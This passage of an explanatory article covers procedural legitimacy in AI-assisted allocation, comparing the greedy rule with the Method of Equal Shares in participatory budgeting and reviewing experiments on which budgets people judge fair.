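# Procedural legitimacy for AI systems that allocate shared resources

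## Legitimacy and participatory budgeting explained

An allocation rule uses inputs such as votes, needs or contributions to determine who gets how much of a limited resource. Cities use such rules to divide public money, charities to distribute donated food, and hospitals to assign organs for transplant. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now help write these rules, apply them and vote under them. Procedural legitimacy concerns whether the way a decision is made gives people good reason to accept the result, and whether they do accept it, even when they get nothing.

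South Dublin County Council, in Ireland, has dealt with a small version of this problem since 2017. In each round, it lets residents of one of its seven electoral areas vote on how to spend €300,000, about 1% of the area's annual budget. According to McDonough (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting in Europe*, residents have so far submitted 1,125 ideas. The council put 126 of these on a ballot and 62 won funding, with 22,000 people voting in all. Nearly nine in ten ideas never reached a ballot, and about half of those that did lost. Their backers have to accept what their neighbours preferred, under a rule that the council chose.

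### Three roles for AI

AI can play three roles in a process like this. It can design the rule, for instance by turning people's judgements about whom to favour into the weights of a formula. It can apply a rule that people have written, by scoring cases or computing the result. Or it can take part in the process under the rule, by casting votes or advising voters.

*Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2022) describes three approaches. For kidney exchange, Freedman and colleagues proposed asking people which patient attributes should count towards priority, then estimating the weight of each attribute from their answers. In homeless services, a model trained on administrative records could predict who will stay housed, which would help staff apply a rule that puts the most vulnerable first. Lee and colleagues had stakeholders build computational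 models of their own views, then used the models to vote on a policy.

Depending on the case, a person who loses out may complain that the formula reflects the wrong values, that the system assessed her situation incorrectly, or that the model voting in her name does not represent her views. Designing a rule and applying it can overlap, though. If a council orders "greatest need first" and leaves a model to estimate need, whoever chose the model's measure of need has written part of the rule.

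### Perceived and normative legitimacy

Perceived legitimacy is how far the people affected by a rule or decision regard it as rightful and acceptable. A rule or decision has normative legitimacy if it meets a moral or political standard of rightful authority, whatever people think of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces perceived legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its participants believe in it. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, reduces legitimacy to the questions of why people put up with others' power over them and whether they should.

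Either kind can exist without the other. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, recounts a settlement conference at which the lawyers on both sides agreed terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer feared that his client would refuse because she badly wanted a hearing. So the judge dressed for court and staged one, with no audience and the plaintiff as the only witness. She gave her account and then agreed to the settlement, whose terms had been set before she spoke. She could still have refused, so she was not simply tricked, but the hearing won her acceptance without giving her testimony any chance to affect the terms.

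The reverse can also happen. Suppose a council publishes its rules in advance, lets every resident vote and counts the votes honestly, but a rumour still spreads that officials fixed the count. The decision is rightful by most standards, even though half the town believes it was rigged.

Philosophers also separate legitimacy from justice. John Rawls held that legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. Philip Pettit tied justice to the content of a social order and legitimacy to how the state imposes it, so a just order can be illegitimate. Pettit's distinction applies to AI allocators because residents could question a system's right to divide a budget even if it might do so more fairly than any council has.

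Surveys capture only perceived legitimacy, and they do so in several ways. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, treat it as a felt obligation to obey, together with trust and confidence in the authorities. Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, looks for voluntary compliance even when a decision goes against a citizen's own interests, so the people to study are those who lose from the decision. What people say can also differ from what they do. In a Californian survey that MacCoun reviews, trust in the authorities and fair treatment predicted acceptance of a decision fairly well (standardised coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32) but compliance only weakly (0.12 and 0.06).

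The political theorist David Beetham argued, against Weber, that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their believing it legitimate is not enough. On that view, whoever surveys residents should ask what they think a fair rule requires, and someone should then check the actual rule against their answers.

### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists often divide legitimacy by the stage of the political process it comes from. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, or government by the people, from output legitimacy, or government for the people. Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, or government with the people, which concerns what happens inside the "black box" of government between input and output. In *Exploring legitimacy in a municipal budget decision in Switzerland*, Hänggli Fricker, Wellings and colleagues (2024) adapted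 this scheme to town budgets. They wrote survey statements for each type of legitimacy and asked respondents to rate them from 0 to 10.

| Kind | In a town budget | A statement from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether residents can propose projects and express preferences | "I could influence the outcome of the decision." |
| Throughput | Whether the screening, voting and counting are fair and open | "I would feel the process for deciding on a project was fair." |
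| Output | Whether the result is good, or acceptable | "I would be able to accept the decision well." |

The meaning of output legitimacy shifts in the last row. For Scharpf, it is about whether policy serves the common welfare. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues describe it as satisfaction with the outcome, "e.g. whether you win or not", but their statement measures willingness to accept the outcome. A resident might think the funded playground is excellent for the town, be sorry that her own project lost, and still accept the result. Outcome favourability, which is whether a decision gives a person what they wanted, needs a separate measure.

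Scholars have often assumed that good results can make up for limited participation, and the reverse. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argue that throughput is different, because good procedure cannot replace participation or results, while bad procedure can discredit both. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues nonetheless rely heavily on procedure. Almost any majority decision leaves a losing group, and since satisfaction with the outcome cannot win that group over, input and throughput have to secure its acceptance.

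Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022) argue in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making* that algorithms strain all three. In *The public legitimacy of artificial intelligence governance*, Lünich and Starke (2026) reviewed surveys from several countries and found that people's views of AI in democratic decisions depend on how transparent, fair, accountable and effective they think it is, and on who benefits.

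### What makes a procedure seem fair

Research on procedural fairness began with legal disputes. In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker distinguished process control, which is control over the presentation of evidence and arguments, from decision control, which is control over the outcome. People who bargain with each other have both. In an adversarial trial, where each side presents its case, they keep only process control. They have neither when an investigating judge gathers the evidence and also rules. When Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students without naming them, a strong majority judged the adversarial trial the fairest. Participatory budgeting gives each resident plenty of process control, through proposals and campaigning, but a very small share of decision control.

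In 1980, Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader list of criteria for fair allocation procedures. Under his criteria, a fair procedure treats people consistently, both across persons and over time. It avoids favouritism and other bias, and uses accurate information to reach good decisions. It also provides a way to correct mistakes, gives those affected a part in the process, and fits general standards of morality.

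In *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), Tyler tested both accounts on 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven criteria independently affected how fairly they felt they had been treated: whether the authorities tried to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to be heard, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and freedom from bias. Consistency, which four earlier studies had found to matter most, was not among them. The weight of each criterion varied with the kind of encounter, though not with the kind of person, so a list drawn from dealings with the police and courts may not fit a budget vote or a waiting list.

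Researchers disagree about why people want a hearing. Thibaut and Walker thought people want one because a chance to argue improves the odds of a good result. Tyler and Allan Lind answered that procedures also tell people where they stand in the group, which is why politeness and respect matter so much. A New Jersey programme from the 1980s supports Tyler and Lind. The state required non-binding arbitration for car negligence claims of up to $15,000, hoping to reduce the load on its courts. Private settlements fell from 92% to 45%, because people who would have settled through their lawyers took the hearing instead. MacCoun reports that in surveys they rated telling their side of the story above winning or saving money. If Tyler and Lind are right, an AI allocator must do more than process the comments it collects. It must also show people that they count, and it is unclear whether being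 heard by a machine can do that.

MacCoun also saw a danger in these findings. If voice and courtesy make people accept bad outcomes, an authority can provide both with little effort, without improving the outcomes.

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2016), Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues argue that democratic governments can gain little acceptance for their policies by adjusting procedure, and that outcome favourability matters much more. Tyler's Chicago results appear to contradict this. Judgements of fairness explained on average 24% of the variation in people's reactions that favourability had left unexplained, while favourability explained only about 1% of what fairness had left unexplained. But Tyler measured how fair people felt the procedure and the outcome to be, and those who had done well tended to judge both fairer. Because governments can change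 a procedure but cannot directly change how fair it feels, experiments that vary the rule itself are more telling than surveys that correlate one opinion with another.

### Participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. It took shape in Porto Alegre, Brazil, after the Workers' Party won the local elections of 1988. Earlier city governments had traded favours and steered money to wealthy districts. The new process began with neighbourhood meetings, ran over several years and covered major spending, from transport and sewage to health and childcare. McDonough credits it with extending water, sewers, schools and primary care to the slums that covered a third of the city, and with drawing in people with low incomes and little schooling.

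The version of participatory budgeting that spread through Europe is more limited than the Porto Alegre original and has four stages. Residents submit ideas, officials check which are eligible, the public votes, and the city delivers the winners. Voting replaces much of the discussion, and usually covers one-off projects and a modest sum. McDonough points out that Porto Alegre's most praised feature, the transfer of power over important decisions to people in poor districts, is largely absent from the European versions. European votes therefore provide little evidence of what the original achieved.

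The process can gain or lose acceptance at each stage. In South Dublin, most of the selection happened at the second stage, where a project had to be new, affordable, deliverable within a year and ineligible for other council funds. At the fourth stage, some projects took several years to complete, and council staff thought the delays damaged the trust the vote was meant to build.

The European format still has advantages for studying legitimacy. The budgets are real, so residents whose projects lose go without them. Researchers can also apply a different rule to the recorded ballots to see which projects would have won. And cities already use different rules. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (Yang, Hausladen and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the ballot formats, or ways for voters to state their preferences: Warsaw let residents approve up to 15 projects, Gdańsk gave them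 five points to distribute, and Kraków asked them to rank three. Cities also differ in the aggregation rule, which turns the ballots into a list of funded projects. Most use the greedy rule, funding projects in order of votes until the money runs out. In 2023, Aarau in Switzerland and Wieliczka and Świecie in Poland adopted the Method of Equal Shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget.

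### Where the comparison with AI allocation is weak

The sums in participatory budgeting are small and discretionary. Someone who accepts losing a flower bed might not accept losing a hospital place, so acceptance of a budget vote could overstate how readily people would accept the same rule where more is at stake. Voting is also voluntary, so the ballots record only the wishes of those who took part. A transplant service, by contrast, has to rank every patient on its list, including those who have never said how it should rank them.

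The largest difference is in what people are claiming. In a budget vote, residents choose among projects, and a resident who voted against a new playground can still take her children there. Organs, housing places and food parcels go to particular people, so there has to be a rule for whose claim comes first. Das takes three possible rules from the political theorist Jon Elster. An institution can help whoever would be worst off without help, whoever would be best off after it, or whoever's welfare would increase the most.

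In an invented example, three patients need the same organ, and their condition is scored out of ten. A transplant would take the first patient from 1 to 3, the second from 4 to 9, and the third from 8 to 10. The first patient would get the organ if the criterion were greatest need, the second if it were greatest gain, and the third if it were best final condition. Transplant services commonly favour the sickest, although treating healthier patients earlier might produce better results overall. Das explains that people fear living in a society that could abandon them, and that adding up the benefits leaves out this fear.

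When individuals make claims, the people deciding are also tempted to judge the individuals. In the 1960s, a committee in Seattle decided who would get dialysis, which was then very scarce. It relied heavily on "social worth", which in practice meant economic status. Voters choosing between a cycle path and a park have little or no temptation to judge individuals this way.

Elster called his subject local justice because institutions develop their principles separately for each good, and a principle that suits one good may not suit another. A rule that the residents of a Swiss town accept for park benches may be a poor guide to what patients would accept for allocating donor livers.

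## How two rules turn the same votes into different budgets

Budget votes may be a weak guide to allocating organs and housing, but they show how much the outcome can depend on the aggregation rule. Suppose a town has 100,000 to spend and ten voters. Six live in the North and approve two projects, N1 and N2, which cost 50,000 each. The other four live in the South and approve S1, which costs 40,000. The town cannot afford all three. It builds N1 and N2 under the greedy rule, but N1 and S1 under the Method of Equal Shares.

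### The greedy rule

The greedy rule goes through the projects in order of votes, funds each one that fits the remaining budget, and skips any that doesn't. N1 and N2 have six votes each and S1 has four, so the two Northern projects use up the whole budget and the South, with 40% of the voters, gets nothing.

Counting votes this way rests on a view of what a vote is worth. Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023), in *Participatory Budgeting*, distinguish two measures of a voter's utility, or how much she gains from a budget. One counts the funded projects she approved. The other adds up the money spent on them, on the assumption that a bigger project is worth more to her. If a town uses the second measure and always picks the project with the most utility per unit of cost, the costs cancel out and only the number of votes matters. This greedy rule comes close to maximising total utility,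 in that adding some unfunded project would always bring the total to at least the highest possible within the budget.

Funding the projects with the highest vote totals can leave most people with nothing. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) describes an imaginary city of four districts where everyone votes only for projects in their own district. The largest district's projects get the most votes and use the whole budget, so the 280,000 people in the other three get nothing. Many cities avoid this by dividing the budget among districts beforehand and holding separate votes. But then a project on a boundary has to be assigned to one district, and parents or cyclists spread across the city cannot pool their votes.

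### The Method of Equal Shares

The Method of Equal Shares protects smaller groups without anyone having to define them in advance. Peters and colleagues, who at the time called it Rule X, adapted it to budgets from a rule for electing committees. It works like this:

1. Divide the budget by the number of voters and credit each voter with an equal share.
2. For each unfunded project, work out how its supporters could cover the cost together. Each pays in proportion to her utility, and anyone who cannot afford that pays whatever she has left.
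3. Fund the project with the lowest price per unit of utility, and deduct the payments.
4. Repeat until no project's supporters can pay for it.

The price of a project p is the smallest number ρ (rho) that solves

Σ min(mᵢ, ρ · uᵢ(p)) = cost(p)

The sum runs over p's supporters, mᵢ is the money voter i has left, and uᵢ(p) is her utility from the project. If the supporters together have less than the project's cost, no ρ solves the equation and the project has to wait or fail.

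In the example, each voter starts with 10,000. If every approved project counts as one unit of utility, ρ is the most any supporter has to pay. Six people can split N1 or N2 for 8,333 each, while S1 would cost its four supporters 10,000 each. The rule therefore funds a Northern project first, and a tie-break makes it N1. The six Northerners then have 10,000 left between them, which is too little for N2. The Southerners spend their 40,000 on S1. The town has 10,000 left, which is not enough for any remaining project on the list.

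Measuring utility by money spent gives the same result here, but the choice of measure can matter a great deal on real ballots. Peters and colleagues cite a 2019 vote in the 16th arrondissement of Paris, where a €560,000 sports refurbishment won 775 votes and a €3,000 board-game project at a school won 670. The board-game project provides far more utility per euro if each approval counts as one unit, but the sports facility comes first if utility grows with cost.

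### What the rule guarantees

The best-known promise attached to Equal Shares is extended justified representation. Suppose the members of a group all approve the same set of projects, and the group's share of the voters is at least as large as the set's share of the budget. Then at least one member must get at least as many approved projects as the set contains. In symbols, let S be the group, T the set of projects, n the number of voters, b the budget, A(i) the projects that voter i approves and W the funded projects:

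If |S|/n ≥ cost(T)/b and T ⊆ A(i) for every i in S, then |A(i) ∩ W| ≥ |T| for some i in S.

The South just qualifies, with 40% of the voters and a project that costs 40% of the budget. The Equal Shares outcome, unlike the greedy one, satisfies the guarantee.

No rule can keep this promise to every member of a group, even in very small elections, but Peters and colleagues proved that for approval ballots Equal Shares always keeps the weaker promise to "at least one member". Until some member of the group runs short, each project in the shared set would cost a member no more than its price divided by the size of the group. The rule always picks the project with the lowest cost per unit of utility, so it never charges members a higher rate for something else while a project from the set is still available. The whole shared set would cost each member at most her share of the budget, so by the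 time the first member runs short, she already has at least as many projects as the set contains. For more general utilities the promise holds "up to one project", meaning that fulfilling it might take one extra project.

The guarantee covers only groups whose members all approve the same set of projects. Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, points out that large groups of this kind are rare in practice, so the guarantee rules out fewer lopsided budgets than one might hope. A newer version, EJR+, requires only that the group agree on a single unfunded project. Skowron extended EJR+ from approval ballots to general utilities and proved that Equal Shares satisfies a strong form of it, again up to one project.

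### Money left over

Equal Shares can stop while the town still has plenty of money, because it never charges a voter for a project she did not support. In the extreme case, two voters each want a different project that costs the entire budget. Neither can pay for her project alone, so the rule funds nothing.

When Faliszewski and colleagues applied the rule to real votes from seven Polish cities, it spent on average only 32% of the budget in citywide votes and 50% when they ran each district separately. Peters and colleagues see a case for leaving the rest unspent if the city can use it elsewhere or carry it over to next year, since the remaining projects arguably lack the support to justify their cost. But cities often cannot do that. Kraiczy, Robinson and Elkind (2025), in *Streamlining Equal Shares*, note that many governments cut a department's next budget if it underspends this one,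 and that residents resent money sitting idle when it could have paid for something they voted for.

A city therefore adds a completion step. The simplest is to spend what remains by the greedy rule. Another is to repeatedly raise every voter's account by one unit and rerun Equal Shares from the start, until no further project fits or the next increase would exceed the budget. Faliszewski and colleagues recommend raising the accounts first, then spending the rest by the greedy rule. Together these steps used 99.9% of the money in citywide votes and 95% in district votes.

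Raising the accounts can leave most of the budget unspent. Kraiczy and colleagues found a real election in which the procedure stopped with less than 15% of the budget spent, because the next increase would have bought an asphalt project that the city could not afford. If the procedure had continued, a gravel project would have replaced the asphalt and spending would have reached 60%. They propose a simplified version of Equal Shares for which a computer can efficiently find every increase that changes the result.

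With approval ballots, neither completion step breaks the promise. Adding projects takes nothing away from anyone, and a group that could buy its projects with small accounts can also buy them with larger ones. But the promise does not cover who benefits from the extra money, and in a citywide vote that money may be most of the budget.

### Proportional to voters or to residents

If two of the four Southern voters stay at home, each of the eight remaining voters gets 12,500 from the same budget. The Northerners can still buy N1, but the two Southerners have only 25,000 towards a project that costs 40,000. Equal Shares funds only N1 and leaves half the budget unspent.

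The completion step then raises all eight accounts together. At about 16,667 each, the Northerners can pay for both of their projects, while the Southerners would need 20,000 each. N2 wins and uses up the remaining money, so the South gets nothing.

| Voters and accounts | North holds | South holds | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten vote, 10,000 each | 60,000 | 40,000 | N1, S1 |
| Two Southerners absent, 12,500 each | 75,000 | 25,000 | N1 |
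| Same eight voters, raised to about 16,667 each | 100,000 | 33,333 | N1, N2 |
| Same eight voters, 10,000 in the North and 20,000 in the South | 60,000 | 40,000 | N1, S1 |

The greedy rule produced this same budget, which violated the guarantee when all ten people voted. With eight voters it satisfies the guarantee, because n is the number of ballots and the South is now a quarter of the voters asking for two-fifths of the money. The rule is proportional to voters, so it leaves out residents who do not vote.

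A city can change this by giving larger accounts to voters in districts with low turnout. In the last row, each Southern voter gets 20,000, so the district holds as much as it would if all four residents had voted, and S1 wins again. Equal Shares works just as well with unequal accounts, so whether to adjust them is a political choice.

Faliszewski and colleagues give three reasons to keep dividing the money equally among voters. Doing so encourages people to take part, gives districts a reason to get their residents to vote, and follows the principle of one person, one vote. With the larger Southern accounts, each Southern voter controls twice as much money as a Northern voter.

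The argument for dividing the budget among residents rather than voters is that the 100,000 belongs to the whole town, including people who were working that day or never heard about the vote, and all four Southerners would use S1. A city that divides its budget among districts by population already does this, since the South would get its 40,000 however few people voted. Faliszewski and colleagues recommend replacing district votes with one citywide vote under Equal Shares, because on the Polish ballots this raised average utility and left fewer voters with nothing. A city that follows their advice without adjusting the accounts also switches from dividing the money among residents to dividing it among voters, perhaps without meaning to.

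The adjustment has its own weakness, because it lets two Southerners spend money on behalf of two neighbours who never said what they wanted. If those neighbours would have preferred a Northern project, giving the South larger accounts misrepresents their preferences.

### What a theorem can settle

A theorem about a voting rule covers every possible set of ballots, so a council can promise extended justified representation before anyone votes, which it cannot do for turnout or satisfaction. Equal Shares also produces a list of payments that residents can check by addition. A supporter of N2 can see that it was not funded because it cost 50,000 and the six Northerners had only 10,000 left.

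Checking a budget produced in some other way is harder. Testing an arbitrary list of projects for extended justified representation is coNP-hard, so no fast general method is known, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. But Skowron showed that a computer can check EJR+ quickly. For each rejected project, the computer starts with all the voters and removes, one by one, those whom the funded projects already serve well enough. If this removes everyone who wanted the project, no group has a valid complaint about it. Otherwise, the remaining voters are a group with a valid complaint.

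Such checks matter more when the rule itself comes from a machine. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) settled a long-standing question about a stronger guarantee called the core. A budget is in the core if no group could use its proportional share of the money to buy a set of projects that every member likes better. The paper proves that such a budget always exists for approval ballots when all projects cost the same. GPT-6 Astra, an AI model made by OpenAI, found both the voting rule that achieves this and the proof in a long session with the researchers, who checked and rewrote the argument. The existence theorem also has a computer-checked proof in the language Lean. Each outcome of the rule comes with a table of payments that proves it is in the core, so residents can verify the guarantee without trusting the system that devised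 the rule.

Skowron (2026), in *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, extended the result to projects of different costs, with a slack of about one project. Some slack is unavoidable. *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty* (2023) proves that the core may contain no budget if voters value projects by their cost.

Only evidence about people can show whether they will accept the outcome. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, for example, students judged Equal Shares the fairer of the two rules. No theorem can show that proportionality is the right standard, and there is a serious case for majority rule.

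In the example, the greedy budget would beat the Equal Shares budget by six to four if the town voted between them, because six of the ten voters get two projects from it and only one from Equal Shares. It also satisfies more approvals in total, 12 to 10. A defender of the greedy rule can add that the Southerners had the same vote as everyone else and were free to propose something that Northerners would also want.

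A 2020 vote in Helenka, a district of the Polish city of Zabrze, is an even harder case for proportionality. *Method of Equal Shares with Bounded Overspending* (Papasotiropoulos, Pishbin and colleagues, 2024) reports that 403 people supported a sports facility costing 310,000, the entire budget, and another 11 supported a plant sculpture costing 6,000. Those 11 voters' share of the budget is about 8,000, so any rule that satisfies extended justified representation has to fund the sculpture. The sports facility then no longer fits, so 97% of the voters get nothing and 304,000 goes unspent.

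Cities can guard against this, but each option has a drawback. They could cap the cost of a project, since Papasotiropoulos and colleagues saw no such paradox where every project cost less than 30% of the budget, but a cap may exclude good ideas. They could compare the two budgets and adopt the greedy one if more voters prefer it. That would fund the sports facility, but in the ten-voter example it would also give the whole budget to the North. Or they could let supporters overspend their accounts within limits, as Papasotiropoulos and colleagues propose. This version satisfied EJR+ up to one project in more than 95% of the real elections they tested, but the council could no longer guarantee that property in advance.

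Helenka is an extreme case, and a proportional rule usually gives up much less average utility. Across the Polish cities that Faliszewski and colleagues studied, the greedy rule's biggest lead in average utility, measured by money spent, was 13%, in Warsaw's citywide votes. Measured by the number of approved projects, Equal Shares was 43% ahead in the same votes, and it cut the share of voters with no funded project from 16% to 6%. Someone who thinks a city budget is for large projects with wide support could still find 13% too much to give up, and no proof about Equal Shares would show they were wrong.

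## Laboratory experiments on which budgeting rules people find fair

In March 2023, Yang and colleagues studied 180 students from Zurich's two main universities, 164 of whom had never heard of participatory budgeting. The students voted on how to spend an imaginary 60,000 Swiss francs. They were then shown a budget produced by the greedy rule and one produced by Equal Shares, and asked which was fairer without being told which rule had produced which.

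The researchers adapted most of the 24 projects on the list from a real Zurich vote. Each of four districts had two projects in each of three categories (transport, culture and nature), one costing 5,000 francs and the other 10,000. To give the students a stake in the outcome, the researchers promised each one up to 20 francs extra, depending on how much money went to the projects that student had chosen.

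### Six ways to fill in a ballot

Each student voted on the same list six times, with a different ballot format each time. Afterwards the students rated how easy each format was and how well it captured their preferences. They also ranked the six formats in the order they would recommend them to a city.

| Order of use | Ballot format | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select any number of projects | 4.93 |
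| 2 | Select five projects | 3.93 |
| 3 | Distribute five points | 4.38 |
| 4 | Distribute ten points | 3.11 |
| 5 | Select five projects and rank them | 2.31 |
| 6 | Distribute ten points among those five | 2.36 |

The unlimited ballot was the easiest to use but came last. The most common complaint, made 105 times, was that it gave voters no clear way to show their priorities. Across all six formats, each additional point for expressiveness on a five-point scale was associated with a recommendation score 0.89 points higher on a scale from 0 to 5. Ease of use had no measurable association with the recommendation score (0.006).

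The table also shows a weakness in the design. Everyone used the formats in the same order, and the last three ranked in the top three. Yang and colleagues reply that familiarity does not seem to explain the ranking, because students did not find the later formats easier. But ease did not drive the recommendations. By the fourth or fifth vote on the same list, students may have known better what they wanted and credited the ballot format for capturing their preferences better.

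*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) reports an experiment that avoided this problem and got a different result. About 1,800 online participants used one format each, and selecting up to five projects scored best for both expressiveness and ease. One possible reason is that some of the other formats, such as ranking all 20 projects, were laborious. Another is that people miss the chance to rank only once they have tried it, in which case a city that has always used approval ballots would hear few complaints about them.

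More expressive ballots reveal more about voters' preferences, which is a reason to want them regardless of how voters feel about them. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) explains that a voter who approves projects that together cost more than the budget reveals little about which of them she would give up. A knapsack ballot makes her choose, because her selection must fit within the budget. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) notes more generally that simpler formats take less effort but capture coarser preferences.

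Real voters seem to manage the extra effort. In *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, Gelauff and Goel (2024) analysed ballots from more than 100 budget votes, mostly in the United States, and found that people took longer over complex ballots but did not abandon them more often. In 17 of the elections, some voters filled in both an approval ballot and a knapsack ballot for the same projects. The projects they chose on the approval ballot cost more on average than those they chose on the knapsack ballot in 13 elections and less in two, with no clear difference in the other two. Gelauff and Goel suggest that knapsack voters pick their favourites first, then spend the rest of the budget on something small.

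The ballot format had less effect on which projects won. In Zurich, every format except the unlimited ballot produced a similar distribution of support, and switching between the greedy rule and Equal Shares changed the funded list more than switching ballots did. The limit on the number of choices can still matter. Gelauff and Goel used ranked ballots from 31 elections and found that budgets based on each voter's first choice differed noticeably from those based on their top five (a similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical proportions). Limiting their votes also made the Zurich students favor their own district more. They gave it 37% of their votes when they could approve any number of projects, and 53% when they had only five points.

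### Two budgets with the names removed

For the second half of the experiment, Yang and colleagues generated votes from 200 fictitious voters and applied both rules to them. Some students saw results from random votes, while others saw results from polarised votes, in which each fictitious voter leaned towards one district and one category. The greedy budget was always labelled "A" and the Equal Shares budget "B".

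On scales from 1 to 5, students rated the Equal Shares budget higher than the greedy budget for both satisfaction and fairness. Average satisfaction was 3.44 for Equal Shares and 2.83 for the greedy rule. Average fairness was 3.61 for Equal Shares and 2.99 for the greedy rule, so students found the greedy budget neutral rather than unfair. After an explanation, the fairness ratings were 3.93 and 2.97.

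Even without the names, students could see what each rule had done, because the results table listed every project's district, category, cost and votes. In the random version, the greedy rule funded nine projects, none of them in the eastern district. Equal Shares funded eleven, with at least two in every district. A student could prefer the second list because it was proportional to the votes, because it left no district out, or because it was longer. The ratings do not show which of these reasons mattered, and a council could include every district and fund more projects without Equal Shares, for example by reserving money for each district and capping project costs.

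### Whether winners and losers agree

The most important result for legitimacy is how fairness ratings varied with personal gain. Yang and colleagues measured a student's gain from each budget as the number of projects it funded among the five the student had selected on the second ballot. Under the greedy rule, students who gained more rated the budget fairer (a correlation of 0.21, p = 0.004). Under Equal Shares, the correlation was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The pattern was the same when they measured gain in francs.

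People who got little from the Equal Shares budget thought the rule was about as fair as people who got a lot did. If this holds in real votes, it is a strong argument for Equal Shares.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Even under the greedy rule, the correlation of 0.21 means that gain accounts for only about 4% of the variation in fairness ratings. The fact that only one of the two correlations is significant does not show that they differ. A rough test that treats them as coming from separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Equal Shares also tends to even out what people gain, and if students' gains varied less under it, the correlation would shrink even if they judged fairness in the same way.

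Satisfaction still depended on winning under both rules. The correlation between a student's satisfaction and the money their five projects received was 0.43 for the greedy budget and 0.20 for Equal Shares. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues analysed the same students' answers and found that, with fairness and trust held constant, the effect of winning on satisfaction was less than half as large under Equal Shares as under the greedy budget (0.881 against 1.953). Perceived fairness had a larger effect on satisfaction under Equal Shares (0.439 against 0.187).

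At the end, the students chose which of the two rules should select the winning projects, knowing that the group's decision would affect their pay. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues found that satisfaction predicted this choice better than fairness did. When a student's satisfaction with one rule's budget was one point higher than with the other's, her odds of choosing that rule were multiplied by about 2.5. A one-point difference in fairness multiplied them by about 1.7. Differences in trust and understanding had no significant effect. This fits the view of Esaiasson and colleagues that outcomes matter more than procedures, although satisfaction is not pure self-interest, because students were also more satisfied with budgets they considered fair.

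### What explanations change

Equal Shares is harder to explain than the greedy rule, which might put a city off. Before the second round of ratings, Yang and colleagues therefore divided the students into three groups and gave each a different explanation:

- **How the rules work.** Students read about 100 words on each rule and saw a simple diagram.
- **How individuals fared.** A graph showed how much money went to projects that each fictitious voter had supported. The greedy budget left more voters with nothing and gave some a great deal.
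- **How districts and categories fared.** Pie charts set each budget's spending beside the make-up of the fictitious electorate. Equal Shares matched it more closely.

The table gives the average fairness ratings before and after, converted to the scale from 1 to 5, with the change in trust.

| Explanation | Fairness, greedy | Fairness, Equal Shares | Trust, greedy | Trust, Equal Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
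| How the rules work | 3.11 to 3.16 | 3.54 to 4.03 | Rose | 3.43 to 3.92 |
| How individuals fared | Just below 3 to just above | 3.63 to 3.80 | Rose | Rose |
| How districts and categories fared | About 3 to 2.69 | 3.64 to 3.97 | Fell slightly | 3.42 to 3.88 |

Equal Shares gained most from a description of how it works, even though many students did not follow it well. Only 49% of the students who read that description said they understood the rule "a lot" or "a great deal", against 87% for the greedy rule. They may have liked the principle of giving every voter an equal part of the budget without being able to work through the steps. That is encouraging for a city that wants to adopt the rule, but it also means people can trust a procedure they cannot check themselves.

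Among students who read how the greedy rule works, trust rose substantially but the fairness rating hardly changed. This makes sense because learning that officials fund the projects with the most votes can reassure people that nobody is cheating without persuading them that this is a fair way to divide the money.

The wording of the trust question changed between the two ratings, which complicates the comparison. Before the explanation, students said how far they agreed that a method was trustworthy. Afterwards, they rated it from "not at all trustworthy" to "very trustworthy". Some of the rise in trust may come from the new labels. But the labels changed in the same way for every group, and trust in the greedy rule rose in two groups and fell slightly in the third, so the labels alone cannot account for the difference between explanations. The fairness question kept its wording, but no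 group rated the budgets twice without an explanation in between, so part of the gain for Equal Shares could come from rating the budgets a second time.

The district charts lowered the greedy rule's fairness rating because they showed how unevenly it had spent the money. They also placed spending next to each district's share of voters, which implies that the two should match. Students who saw how individuals fared also learned that the average voter had approved a larger part of the greedy rule's spending, and in that group its fairness rating rose slightly. A council's choice of which figures to publish therefore influences how fair people find a rule, even when the figures are accurate.

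Researchers interviewed people involved in participatory budgeting in Chicago for *What Can Interactive Visualization do for Participatory Budgeting in Chicago?* (2024). When shown a chart comparing voters' demographics with the census, one interviewee suggested asking voters what they considered fair instead of building in one definition of fairness. Some worried that publishing cost estimates would make residents suspect corruption or waste, but another thought the estimates would build trust by giving people realistic expectations.

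### Choosing a budget for other people

Yang and colleagues conclude that voters have a strong intuition for proportional representation. Earlier experiments with 215 Israeli and Polish students suggest otherwise. Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021), in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, asked 100 of the students to imagine running a shopping mall with five stores and a grant of 10 million shekels. A table showed the cost of each of five projects and how much it would add to each store's revenue. In each of five such problems, the students picked the best of five affordable sets of projects, with each set produced by a different rule.

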